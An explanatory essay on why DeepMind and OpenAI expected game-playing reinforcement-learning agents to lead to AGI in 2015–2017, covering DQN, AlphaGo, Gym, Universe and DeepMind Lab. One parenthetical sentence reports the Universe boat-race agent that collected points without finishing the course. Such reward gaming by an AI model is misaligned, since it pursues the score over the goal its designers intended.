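# Games and simulated environments as the expected road to AGI, 2015–2017

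## What a learning agent is, and why labs turned to games

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that could do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015, both made AGI their stated aim. DeepMind's founders wrote on Google's blog in March 2016 that they had started the company to create general-purpose AI that learns on its own. OpenAI's Brockman and Sutskever later defined AGI in economic terms in *The OpenAI Mission*, as automated systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Yet much of what the two labs showed the public between 2015 and 2017 was programs playing games such as Atari titles, Go and Dota. The best-known AI systems of 2026, by contrast, began as text predictors. Why did leading labs expect a game-playing agent, rather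 than a text predictor, to grow into AGI?

Labs turned to games largely because their researchers thought of intelligence as success in acting. These researchers had a standard way to describe a machine that acts.

### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, which in turn change what it meets next. Whatever it acts in, be it a game, a simulator or some other software, is its environment. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, in a loop:

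1. The environment sends an observation. In an Atari game this is the picture on the screen.
2. The agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, selects an action, such as moving the joystick left.
3. The environment changes and returns a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In an Atari game this is the change in the score.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Then the loop starts again.

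Training runs through this loop millions of times. When the policy is a deep neural network, researchers call the method deep RL.

A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to aim at more than the next point. What it maximises is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points 50 steps later. With γ = 0.95, the 10 points are worth 10 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.77, so the agent takes the single point. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 6, so the agent waits. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 20 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

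Two other kinds of training were in wide use. Supervised learning shows a network examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs, and adjusts it to match those answers. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the network picks up structure from the data alone, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. In RL nobody supplies the right action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) explained why that is harder for deep networks. The only feedback is one number, often sparse, noisy and thousands of steps late, consecutive observations are nearly alike, and the data change whenever the agent's behaviour does. The changing data were also part of RL's appeal, because an agent that improves reaches parts of the game it has never seen and so generates new training material, while a text predictor has only the corpus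 that people collected for it.

### A measure that adds up environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already argued that a general intelligence could be built on a signal as limited as a running score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

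The agent then needs some way to find out what the goal is. Building in a goal would limit each agent to that goal. People tell each other their goals in language, but Legg and Hutter thought it too strong to assume that an agent understands language, since people can't explain a goal even to a dog or a cat. Reward requires neither a built-in goal nor language, and the designer of an environment can attach it to anything, from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

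Their formal measure adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π and each environment is μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capping the total at 1 let Legg and Hutter drop γ, which they objected to because for any fixed horizon some task needs a longer one. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This weighting follows Occam's razor, since an agent that does not know which environment it is in should bet on the simpler explanation, and an agent that does so scores higher.

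In a world with just two environments, a coin-guessing game with K = 3 and chess with K = 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real values of K would be far larger.) A chess specialist that scores 1 at chess and 0 at coins gets 0.031. An all-rounder that scores 0.5 at both gets 0.078, two and a half times as much. Legg and Hutter used the same reasoning to rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation. That learner scores a little in almost every environment, while Deep Blue scores nothing outside chess.

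No term in the sum is negative, so competence in one more environment can only raise the total. This makes doing well in more environments look like being more general, and it suggests a research programme of collecting environments and building agents that do well in more and more of them. K is not computable, so any real test has to use a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the definition practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, when Legg was already at DeepMind. Predicting text fits into the scheme as an environment that rewards correct guesses, but it is only one of infinitely many tasks.

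The formula supports the research programme less firmly than it seems to. In the toy world above, a specialist in the coin game would score 0.125 and beat the all-rounder, so the weights determine much of what counts as general. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) pointed out that "all tasks" has no meaning until someone specifies how likely each task is, and they noted a rival scheme that weights tasks by the complexity of their simplest solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Labs are also limited to the environments they can get, and commercial video games are far from a random sample of computable worlds. Companies made them for human eyes, hands and patience, so fifty of them may be quite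 similar to one another.

### The Atari agent

Video games were nonetheless the first large sample available. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave learning programs a single interface for playing hundreds of games on a software copy of the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the early 1980s. They offered it as a test of general agents, which are not tied to any one domain. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most later RL publications drew their evidence from it.

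DeepMind's agent for these games, the deep Q-network or DQN, took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. For each possible joystick action the network put out one number, Q, an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually took the action with the highest Q and now and then a random one, in order to explore. Training then moved the estimate towards a target:

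r + γ · (the highest Q available on the next screen)

The agent estimated an action's value as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Over repeated updates, the effect of rewards and penalties spread back, one step at a time, to the actions that led to them. Because consecutive frames are so alike, the agent stored its most recent million steps and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

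In the 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues tested the agent on seven games, using one design and nearly identical settings. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human on three. In Breakout it averaged 168 points to the human's 31, but in Seaquest it scored only 1,705 to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed such gaps to the long-term strategy those games require.

Two years later, *Nature* published a larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). It trained DQN on 49 games, using 50 million frames of each, or about 38 days of play. DQN outscored the best previous learning methods on 43 games. On 29, it passed 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) highlighted a strategy in Breakout that nobody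 had programmed. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out the bricks from the back.

Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors, came last of the 49, partly because the agent gave less weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and some fifteen decisions a second, a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one. A worse problem was that an agent exploring at random hardly ever scores its first points there, so it has nothing to learn from.

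Mnih and colleagues cited Legg and Hutter's paper for their goal, a single algorithm that could master a wide range of tasks. The result was strong by that standard. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network on each, so nothing learned in Pong was of any use in Boxing. The agents also did not reach "human level" in every game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a 2020 paper for success in 57 games. By 2017 researchers were also testing their Atari agents in so many different ways that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues wrote an article about the problem, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

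### AlphaGo

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and games of about 150 moves, which puts exhaustive search out of reach. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described how DeepMind's program AlphaGo got round this, in stages:

1. A network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It guessed the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.
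2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It went on to beat the original predictor in more than 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to estimate, from a position alone, who would win. Its training data were 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When the team had used many positions from the same games, the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.
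4. During a match, a tree search put these parts together. The predictor of human moves proposed which lines to explore, and the value network, along with quick simulated playouts, judged where they led.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on a full board without a handicap. In Seoul, between 9 and 15 March 2016, it won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind called the top player of the past decade (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). DeepMind estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game.

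That move is probably the best clue to why reward looked more promising than prediction. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that the aim was to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them". A network that only predicts human moves appears to be limited to human-level play, and self-play offered a way past that limit.

AlphaGo's success, however, depended on prediction as well as reward. Its training began with predicting human moves, and in the final program the network that predicted them guided the search better than the stronger network from stage 2. Silver and colleagues thought this was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL settles on a single best one. The self-play stage contributed to the final program through the value network. DeepMind's founders also cautioned on Google's blog after the match that a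 machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

### Cheap, fast, safe and already scored

Labs also had practical reasons to use games. The 49 Atari runs add up to more than five years of continuous play, which no robot could have supplied. AlphaGo's value network needed 30 million separate games. DeepMind expected each game against Lee Sedol to last four to five hours, and at that pace 30 million games would take over 13,000 years. A simulator runs faster than real time, on many machines at once, and is easy to restart. A crash in a racing game damages nothing. Games also come with a score, so nobody has to label data or debate what counts as success, and researchers can readily compare an agent's results with those of human players. Hassabis called games "the perfect platform" for developing and testing algorithms quickly.

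By the end of 2016, DeepMind was describing its work as two parts, developing more capable agents and building more complex environments to train them in (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reviewed the new platforms that DeepMind and other labs were building. They observed that seemingly any task fits the format of observations, actions and rewards, but worried that the growing collection of tasks had no clear criteria for inclusion. One platform in their review, Facebook's CommAI-env, focused on language, but its learner still worked through tasks of rising difficulty instead of predicting a body of text.

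| Date | Platform or event | Released or staged by | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Gym | OpenAI | One interface to many RL tasks, Atari games included |
| May 2016 | ViZDoom | Academic researchers | The shooter Doom, played from the screen image |
| July 2016 | Project Malmo | Microsoft | Custom 3D tasks inside Minecraft |
| November 2016 | TorchCraft | Facebook | A link from machine-learning code to StarCraft: Brood War |
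| December 2016 | DeepMind Lab | DeepMind | First-person 3D mazes and other tasks |
| December 2016 | Universe | OpenAI | About 1,000 environments, played by screen, keyboard and mouse |
| August 2017 | StarCraft II interface | DeepMind and Blizzard | A modern strategy game opened to learning agents |
| August 2017 | Dota 2 match | OpenAI | A one-against-one win over a professional player |

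## One agent for many tasks: OpenAI Gym and Universe

DeepMind had trained a separate network for each Atari game. In 2016 OpenAI set out to train a single agent on many tasks, so that what it learned on the early ones would help with later ones. For this purpose it released Gym in April, which gave researchers one set of commands for many environments, and Universe in December, which was meant to turn any computer program into an environment.

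### The argument for breadth

OpenAI set out the plan most fully in *Universe* (2016), the post that launched the platform. It argued that even the best AI systems remained narrow. AlphaGo could win at Go, but it couldn't learn a different board game from an explanation of the rules. OpenAI traced this to the way labs trained agents. Each agent started from scratch and would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until it learned to repeat whatever brought reward. OpenAI took general problem-solving ability to mean solving new, hard tasks quickly, which an agent can't do without earlier experience to draw on. It therefore wanted to train one agent on a wide range of tasks, so that the agent could build up knowledge of the world and strategies to reuse.

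That is a stricter standard than adding up scores across environments. A thousand separate networks, with a switch to select the right one, would do well on a thousand known games but be useless on a new one.

OpenAI argued convincingly that a general agent must bring experience to a new task, but training on many games is a good way to provide that experience only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that the network will learn what the games have in common rather than a separate trick for each. The second is that learning from reward is a good way to acquire knowledge about the world. OpenAI's argument leaves open where the experience should come from, and watching people or reading text might work as well as playing.

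OpenAI had already committed itself to this direction in June 2016, when it published a set of technical goals. OpenAI planned a "living metric" of its own progress, which would measure how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal" across a wide range of environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, with the user's intention added. Gym environments would make up the metric, all with the same format for observations and actions so that one agent could run on every one of them. The other goals were three projects:

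- a robot, bought off the shelf, that could do basic housework
- an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language, and ask about it if the description was ambiguous
- a single agent able to solve any game in the metric

OpenAI expected that learning games quickly would require, in addition to RL, large advances in generative models, which are networks that learn to produce data resembling their training data. It also expected its current ideas to fall short of the long-term goal. It saw promising methods for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation. OpenAI listed language as another kind of task for the agent, alongside games and housework, but not as the material from which the agent would learn about the world.

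### Gym's two commands

OpenAI first built Gym to speed up its own research. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk's AI initiative opened an online dojo* (2016), the lab said it released Gym because existing open-source environments lacked variety and were awkward to set up, and because researchers had trouble reproducing one another's results without a standard.

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, set out the whole exchange between agent and environment in a few lines of code. Two commands do nearly all the work:

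- *reset* puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation.
- *step* carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward, a true-or-false value named "done", and some extra information for debugging.

A program calls *reset* once, then calls *step* repeatedly until "done" is true, which means the game is over or time has run out. This sequence is one episode, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected total reward per episode.

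The main benefit of a shared interface is that researchers write less connecting code. Suppose they have 10 learning algorithms and 50 environments, each with its own way of exchanging data. Testing every algorithm in every environment takes 500 pieces of connecting code. With a shared interface, each algorithm and each environment needs only one, for a total of 60. A researcher could then move an algorithm from one Atari game to another by changing a name. Gym's first release included small textbook problems, exercises such as adding long numbers, Atari games, Go against an existing program, and simulated robots.

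Brockman and colleagues standardised the environment but not the agent, so that researchers could build agents however they liked. They gave every environment a version number, because old and new scores cannot be compared if the task has changed. They also wanted researchers to report how long an algorithm took to learn along with its final score, since anyone with enough computing power can raise the final score.

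Gym's design could not prevent researchers from tailoring algorithms to its tests. In supervised learning, an organiser can hide the test answers, but in reinforcement learning a researcher usually tests an agent on the game it was trained on, and may have adjusted the algorithm's settings to suit that game. A fair test would run everybody's code on environments they had never seen. Brockman and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they asked users to publish their code and a written description, and hoped that peer review would expose algorithms that fitted only one task.

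Gym alone did not put the breadth argument into practice. Brockman and colleagues wrote that its tasks were "meant to be solved from scratch" and left sequences of tasks for later. The environments shared the same commands, but their observations and actions differed. An Atari game could return a picture or the contents of the console's memory, while a robot task had its own observations and actions, so a network built for one could not be used on the other without changes.

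Even so, Gym outlasted everything else described here. OpenAI let maintenance lapse by late 2020 and handed the code to outside developers in early 2021, according to the Farama Foundation, which now maintains it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) described its successor, which is also meant to let any algorithm work with any environment.

### How Universe worked

Universe solved the problem of mismatched contents by using a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, an interface that already works with nearly all software.

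1. The program ran inside a Docker container, a sealed package that holds a piece of software and everything it needs to run. For a browser game, a script in the container opened the Chrome browser, loaded the game and clicked through the opening menus.
2. VNC, a standard system for operating a distant computer, sent the agent the picture on the screen, 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high.
3. The agent sent back keyboard and mouse events over the same connection, for instance "press the up arrow".
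4. A separate neural network in the container read the score off the screen. A second channel passed it to the agent as reward.

A piece of client software wrapped all this in Gym's commands, so to a learning algorithm the result looked like any other Gym environment.

OpenAI had to build the score reader itself. With Atari games, researchers could look up the score in the console's memory, but every browser game stores its score differently. Ordinary text-recognition software could read clean lettering but failed on the odd fonts, moving backgrounds and animations of real games. OpenAI also wanted one process to drive 20 environments at 60 frames a second. Reading every frame in full would have required moving 3 gigabytes of data each second, so its engineers wrote their own VNC client that updated its copy of each screen incrementally.

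The design required no access to a program's source code, so in principle an agent could edit a spreadsheet or design a building through the same connection it used for racing games. People could operate every environment without instruction, so agents' scores could be compared with human scores. Their sessions were also easy to record, and the recordings proved important.

At launch, Universe included 1,000 games written in Flash, then a common format for small browser games. OpenAI had picked them from more than 30,000. Only 100 had a reward function. OpenAI suggested that the rest could be used for unsupervised learning or for collecting human demonstrations, but RL as it stood could not use them. Universe also included the Atari games and 80 browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged in difficulty from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a mock email program.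 OpenAI had also begun work on realistic tasks, such as finding a flight with given details on a recorded copy of a booking site. Game companies including EA, Valve and Microsoft Studios had given permission for many larger games that had not yet been added.

OpenAI treated Universe as a major project, and its credits include Brockman, Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Dario Amodei. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark took the effort spent on it as a sign that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation. He argued that fixed datasets had been the key resource for training classifiers, but agents needed environments to act in. He thought Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft were building their own platforms for the same reason.

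OpenAI's model for what Universe might achieve was ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had deliberately made its recognition test nearly impossible, and error rates then fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. The comparison was imperfect because Universe launched with a thousand environments but no overall score, such as ImageNet's error rate, for the whole field to improve. OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer, the use of earlier learning on new tasks, "in upcoming weeks".

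### What the first agents managed

OpenAI's first test was Pong. It is among the easiest Atari games, but this version ran at four times normal speed and over a network connection, so the agent had to make precise movements in spite of delays. After an hour of training the agent reached +17 on a scale from −21 to +21. People playing at the same speed managed only −11. Several racing games also gave way to RL after standard adjustments such as rescaling the rewards. (A boat race in Universe became a famous case of an agent that collected points without finishing the course.)

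These were sensible tests of the system, and they showed that agents could learn fast reactions despite variable delays. They provided little evidence that one agent could learn many tasks. Pong is well suited to trial and error because every rally ends in a point for one side, which gives the agent frequent feedback. OpenAI also did not report an agent that learned one Universe game faster because it had played others.

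Reinforcement learning (RL) failed on some of the browser tasks. OpenAI solved these with behavioural cloning, in which a network is trained by supervised learning to imitate recordings of a person doing the task. RL could then improve the network further. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo in the same order, first to predict human moves and then by RL.

### The data budget

RL needs a great deal of experience, and a Universe environment could supply it no faster than a person could play. OpenAI described a typical arrangement for slither.io, an online game in which players steer growing snakes. One agent controlled 32 copies of the game and took in 5 frames a second from each:

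32 × 5 = 160 observations a second

160 × 86,400 seconds = about 13.8 million observations a day

DeepMind's DQN had trained on 50 million frames for each Atari game, which would take 3.6 days at Universe's pace. Repeating that for each of the 100 Flash games that had rewards would take almost a year. Training one network on many levels at once can take even longer. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, which are far more alike than a random set of Flash games. They ran 188 copies in parallel and needed hundreds of millions of steps. The slither.io arrangement would take three weeks to run 300 million steps.

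If the same 32 copies could run at 100 times normal speed, they would yield 1.38 billion observations a day, and the year of Flash games would shrink to less than four days. Universe ran in real time, so it could make up the difference only by running more copies, each a whole desktop with an open browser. OpenAI could connect one agent to hundreds of environments, and with 320 copies the year would shrink to about five weeks. Running in real time therefore made broad training slow and expensive, but not impossible. Still, research depends on repeating an experiment many times with small changes, and five weeks is a long wait for each attempt.

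OpenAI chose the low frame rate, though more frames were available, because the algorithms of the time struggled to connect events many steps apart. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, an agent looks about 100 steps ahead. That is less than two seconds of play at 60 frames a second, but 20 seconds at 5 frames a second. The lower rate also meant that the agent had less data and reacted somewhat more slowly.

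XinReality's wiki article *OpenAI Universe* gives a second-hand result that shows how slowly the agents learned. After six days of training, an agent averaged about 1,000 points, while Rafal Jozefowicz, an OpenAI researcher, averaged 1,400 after five hours of play.

### Why delay did harm

An ordinary Gym environment does not change between steps, so the next observation is the same whether the agent takes a millisecond or an hour to choose an action. The programs in OpenAI's *Universe* kept running while the agent chose. In the guide released with the code, the developers warned that an agent could take no "thinking breaks" and had to send actions at all times.

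Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to compute an action, and the action took another 30 to have an effect. The total of 150 milliseconds is shorter than a typical human reaction time, which OpenAI put at 250, but the delay made learning harder. At 60 frames a second, nine frames pass in 150 milliseconds, so the picture that prompted an action is out of date when the action takes effect. A reward that arrives after one action may be the result of an earlier one. An algorithm could learn to allow for a constant delay, but this one varied with the network. The same sequence of actions could also turn out differently on a second run, which makes it harder to tell whether a change to the algorithm helped.

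### Why random clicking fails

Rewards that the agent never finds are a deeper problem than delays, which engineers can shorten. The problem was worst on the browser tasks, which most resembled useful work.

On a Universe screen of 1,024 × 768 pixels, a random click hits a given button of 100 × 40 pixels about once in 197 tries. Suppose an agent must click five such buttons in the right order and gets a reward only at the end. If stray clicks do no harm, an agent clicking at random needs nearly 1,000 clicks on average, which takes less than seven seconds at 160 clicks a second. If any wrong click spoils the attempt, all five clicks must hit, and the odds of that are 1 in 197⁵, or roughly 1 in 300 billion. At the same speed, the first success would take about 290 years on average. With three buttons and the same rule, it would take less than two days.

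Real websites lie between these cases, but many are closer to the unforgiving one. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) gave booking flights and answering emails as examples of tasks where "a single mistake can ruin the entire sequence of actions". As in Montezuma's Revenge, learning stalls because the agent has no first success to learn from. A simulator 100 times faster would cut the 290 years to about three, but adding a sixth button would cancel the gain. Liu and colleagues noted that the usual remedy was to train the agent first on human demonstrations.

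Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built the web platform in *World of Bits* around that remedy. They paid crowdworkers to write questions that could be answered on a website and to record themselves finding the answers with keyboard and mouse. Because live sites change, the researchers saved the web traffic and gave the agent a frozen copy. Agents trained with a mixture of cloning and RL completed a range of the tasks. The demonstrations showed the agent where a person booking a flight clicks, but that person already knows what a date is and what "departure" means. The agent had to learn those meanings, if at all, from pixels and examples.

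### How Universe ended

OpenAI publicly gave up on Universe on 5 April 2018, sixteen months after the launch. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explained that the lab had failed to get good results from it. The environments ran asynchronously (they did not wait for the agent), could run only in real time, and were often unreliable because the software had to work out the state of a game from its screen. Errors in reading the screen corrupt the reward. If the software reads a score of 100 as 700, the agent receives 600 points it did not earn and learns to repeat whatever it was doing.

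Work on Universe had probably slowed well before the announcement. The last dated change in the guide to OpenAI's code is from 8 February 2017, two months after the launch. Ecosyste.ms' *universe-starter-agent* lists the last update to the accompanying sample agent as 7 April 2018, two days after the announcement.

OpenAI apparently never released the transfer benchmark it had promised for Universe. It held a transfer contest in April 2018, but used Gym Retro, the platform that replaced Universe. For that contest, Nichol and colleagues reviewed earlier evidence of transfer between video games. They cited work on Atari, Super Mario Bros. and DeepMind Lab, but none on Universe.

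Gym Retro reversed Universe's main design decision. It ran old console games in emulators, so Nichol and colleagues could again read the score from a known place in memory. That made the environments fast and dependable, but OpenAI could no longer claim what had made Universe remarkable, because a memory address in a Sega game doesn't help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI also archived Gym Retro's code, on 29 May 2026.

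OpenAI's three reasons all concern engineering, and they only partly explain Universe's failure. The new platform removed all three faults, yet OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports that the lab's algorithms still struggled with games that gave sparse rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. The lab expected to need techniques that nobody had developed yet. A better-built Universe would have had the same problems, especially in the browser. But its failure is weak evidence against training one agent on many tasks, because OpenAI never reported the experiment that the launch post called for, in which one agent trains across hundreds of these tasks and then tries a new one.

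### Karpathy's verdict

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's turn to RL on games had been "a misstep", one that early OpenAI had also made. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI. He wanted a system that could do knowledge work in the real digital world, as an accountant does, so his part of Universe was the agent that used web pages.

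Karpathy was just as critical of that project, saying it came so early that OpenAI should not have been working on it. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets too little reward to learn from, however much compute it uses. It lacked the representations of words, pages and objects that a network acquires from pretraining on large amounts of text. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model has to come first.

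The browser results support Karpathy's account of why the web agent failed, because RL from scratch got stuck on some of those tasks and imitating people let the agent make progress again. Universe provides no evidence for his stronger claim, that a language model has to come first, because OpenAI never trained an agent across its tasks at scale. That claim rests on what happened later with language models.

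Patel argued for the original plan by telling Karpathy that animals make sense of the world without labels or language, so an AI should be able to look at a computer screen and work everything out from the beginning. Karpathy answered that animals do not begin from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, an ability that must come from evolution rather than trial and error. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, and he regards pretraining on internet text as a crude but workable substitute. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle and replied that pretraining supplies both. He even suspects that this knowledge hurts agents, because they rely on it too heavily and do poorly on tasks that go beyond what the internet contains.

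## Learning inside a simulated world: DeepMind Lab

In December 2016, the same month OpenAI released Universe, DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world that an agent sees in first person. OpenAI hoped that training on a wide range of existing software would make an agent general, while DeepMind put more weight on the kind of world in which the agent learned.

*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and adds an argument from natural history. The only general intelligences we know of arose through evolution, development and learning, in a physical world and with an animal's senses. An unknown but possibly large part of that intelligence may result directly from the richness of the surroundings, and probably would not arise without it. In the post announcing the release, Beattie and colleagues asked readers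 to imagine growing up inside Space Invaders or Pac-Man, and doubted that anyone would become very intelligent there. A detailed simulation could offer much of the real world's richness without the cost and slowness of robots.

The argument also explains why DeepMind wanted to improve agents and environments together. An Atari screen usually shows the whole playing field, so an agent gains little from a long memory. In a first-person maze, nearly everything is out of sight, so an agent without memory will keep walking down the same dead end.

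The natural history is weak evidence because it shows only that rich surroundings accompanied intelligence in animals, not that a machine needs them. Evolution is also an ingredient in this account, so Karpathy's point about the newborn zebra applies here too.

### A floating orb with a camera

DeepMind built DeepMind Lab on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter whose code was public. The agent's body is a hovering orb with thrusters for moving and a camera that swivels. At each step the agent receives the camera's view and a reward. Researchers could also give it the distance to every point in the image and the orb's speed, but Beattie and colleagues found that pixels and reward were enough for training. The agent can move in any direction, jump, crouch, look around and fire a tagging gadget, and it can do several of these at once.

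DeepMind Lab pauses until the agent acts, so it does not have the delays that affected Universe. With a graphics card, a simple maze ran at nearly 1,000 low-resolution frames per second, about 17 times normal playing speed.

Researchers could write new levels in Lua, a scripting language, and decide where objects lay, how opponents behaved and what earned a reward. They could draw a map in a text file, with asterisks for walls and letters for doors, or have a script produce a new map for every episode. A DeepMind researcher interested in memory could build a level that required it, while Universe had offered only the tasks that game companies had made. The Lab's example levels fell into four families.

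| Task family | What earns reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit gathering | Apples earn a little and melons a lot; lemons cost points | Telling objects apart and steering towards the right ones |
| Fixed mazes | Reaching a goal from a random starting point | Long-term knowledge of one layout |
| New maze each episode | Reaching the goal as often as possible in three minutes | Exploring an unknown place, then using its layout |
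| Laser tag | One point for each computer-controlled opponent tagged | Aiming, anticipating movement and holding useful ground |

The two maze families required different kinds of memory. If the maze never changed, training could store its layout in the network's weights over thousands of episodes. In a new maze, the agent had a few minutes to find the goal and remember the way back. Some fixed mazes required both kinds of memory because the goal moved each episode. In some laser-tag levels, the opponents changed colour and texture every episode so that an agent could not succeed by firing at anything red.

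### UNREAL: more to learn from than the score

In a maze, as in Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) dealt with this by giving the agent extra things to learn from the same experience. They called the agent UNREAL and tested it on Labyrinth, an early version of DeepMind Lab.

UNREAL started from an existing DeepMind agent, A3C. Many copies of A3C play in parallel and train one shared network, which puts out both a policy and an estimate of the return. If an action turns out better than the estimate, the policy makes it more likely. Part of the network is recurrent, meaning that it passes information from one step to the next, and this serves as the agent's memory. Jaderberg and colleagues added three auxiliary tasks:

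1. **Pixel control.** They divided the middle of the picture into a grid of 20 × 20 cells. For each cell, the network learned which actions would change its pixels most over time. It learned this by RL, with the amount of change as a made-up reward.
2. **Reward prediction.** From three consecutive frames, the network predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero.
3. **Value replay.** The network used experience replay, as DQN had, to improve its estimates of the return.

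Training reduced a single weighted sum of errors:

L = L(A3C) + λ₁·L(value replay) + λ₂·ΣL(pixel control) + λ₃·L(reward prediction)

Each L is the error on one task, each λ sets how much that task counts, and Σ sums over the 400 cells. The tasks helped because they trained the same layers that the agent used to see and, for pixel control, to remember, although the agent never acted on what it had learned about changing pixels. By the time a reward came, the network could already tell a wall from a doorway and had learned what turning left does to the view.

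Suppose that one step in 500 brings a reward. A predictor trained on random steps could be right almost every time by always predicting zero. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore chose the predictor's training examples so that half of them ended in a reward, which in this case makes rewards 250 times as common. Training the policy or the return estimates on the same sample would distort them, because rewards would appear far more common than they are. The reward predictor can safely use a skewed sample because it only shapes how the network represents its visual input.

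Jaderberg and colleagues explained why they chose control over plain prediction using the example of a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to grasp a red toy, crawl to a red object or cry until a parent brings one, skills that are also useful for other goals. It would not need any of these skills just to reproduce the red in the current picture.

Their results on three maze levels support this. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, and predicting the changes came second. An agent that learned to reconstruct its input picture improved faster at first but ended up worse than plain A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected it had concentrated on scenery, since the objects that bring reward are seldom in view. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a different DeepMind agent that also did better with well-chosen predictions. It learned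 to estimate depth, which helps with avoiding obstacles, and to recognise when it had returned to a place.

Across 13 Labyrinth levels, with an expert human's score as 100%, UNREAL raised the mean from A3C's 54% to 87% and the median from 45% to 92%. Only the median more than doubled, although Jaderberg and colleagues said the mean did. On average, UNREAL matched A3C's best performance in a tenth of the steps. On 57 Atari games, its mean was 880% and its median 250%, which indicates that a few enormous scores pulled up the mean. The figures come from the best three of 50 training runs with different settings. This inflates the absolute scores, but A3C's runs were selected the same way, so the improvement appears to be real.

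### Learning what words mean

Legg and Hutter had not wanted to assume that an agent understands language, but DeepMind later used reward to teach an agent some. Hermann, Hill and colleagues added written instructions to the Lab in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). An agent told to "pick the pink striped ladder" might find that ladder along with a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. The agent began without knowing what any of the words meant or that they mattered, and it earned a positive reward only for picking the pink striped ladder.

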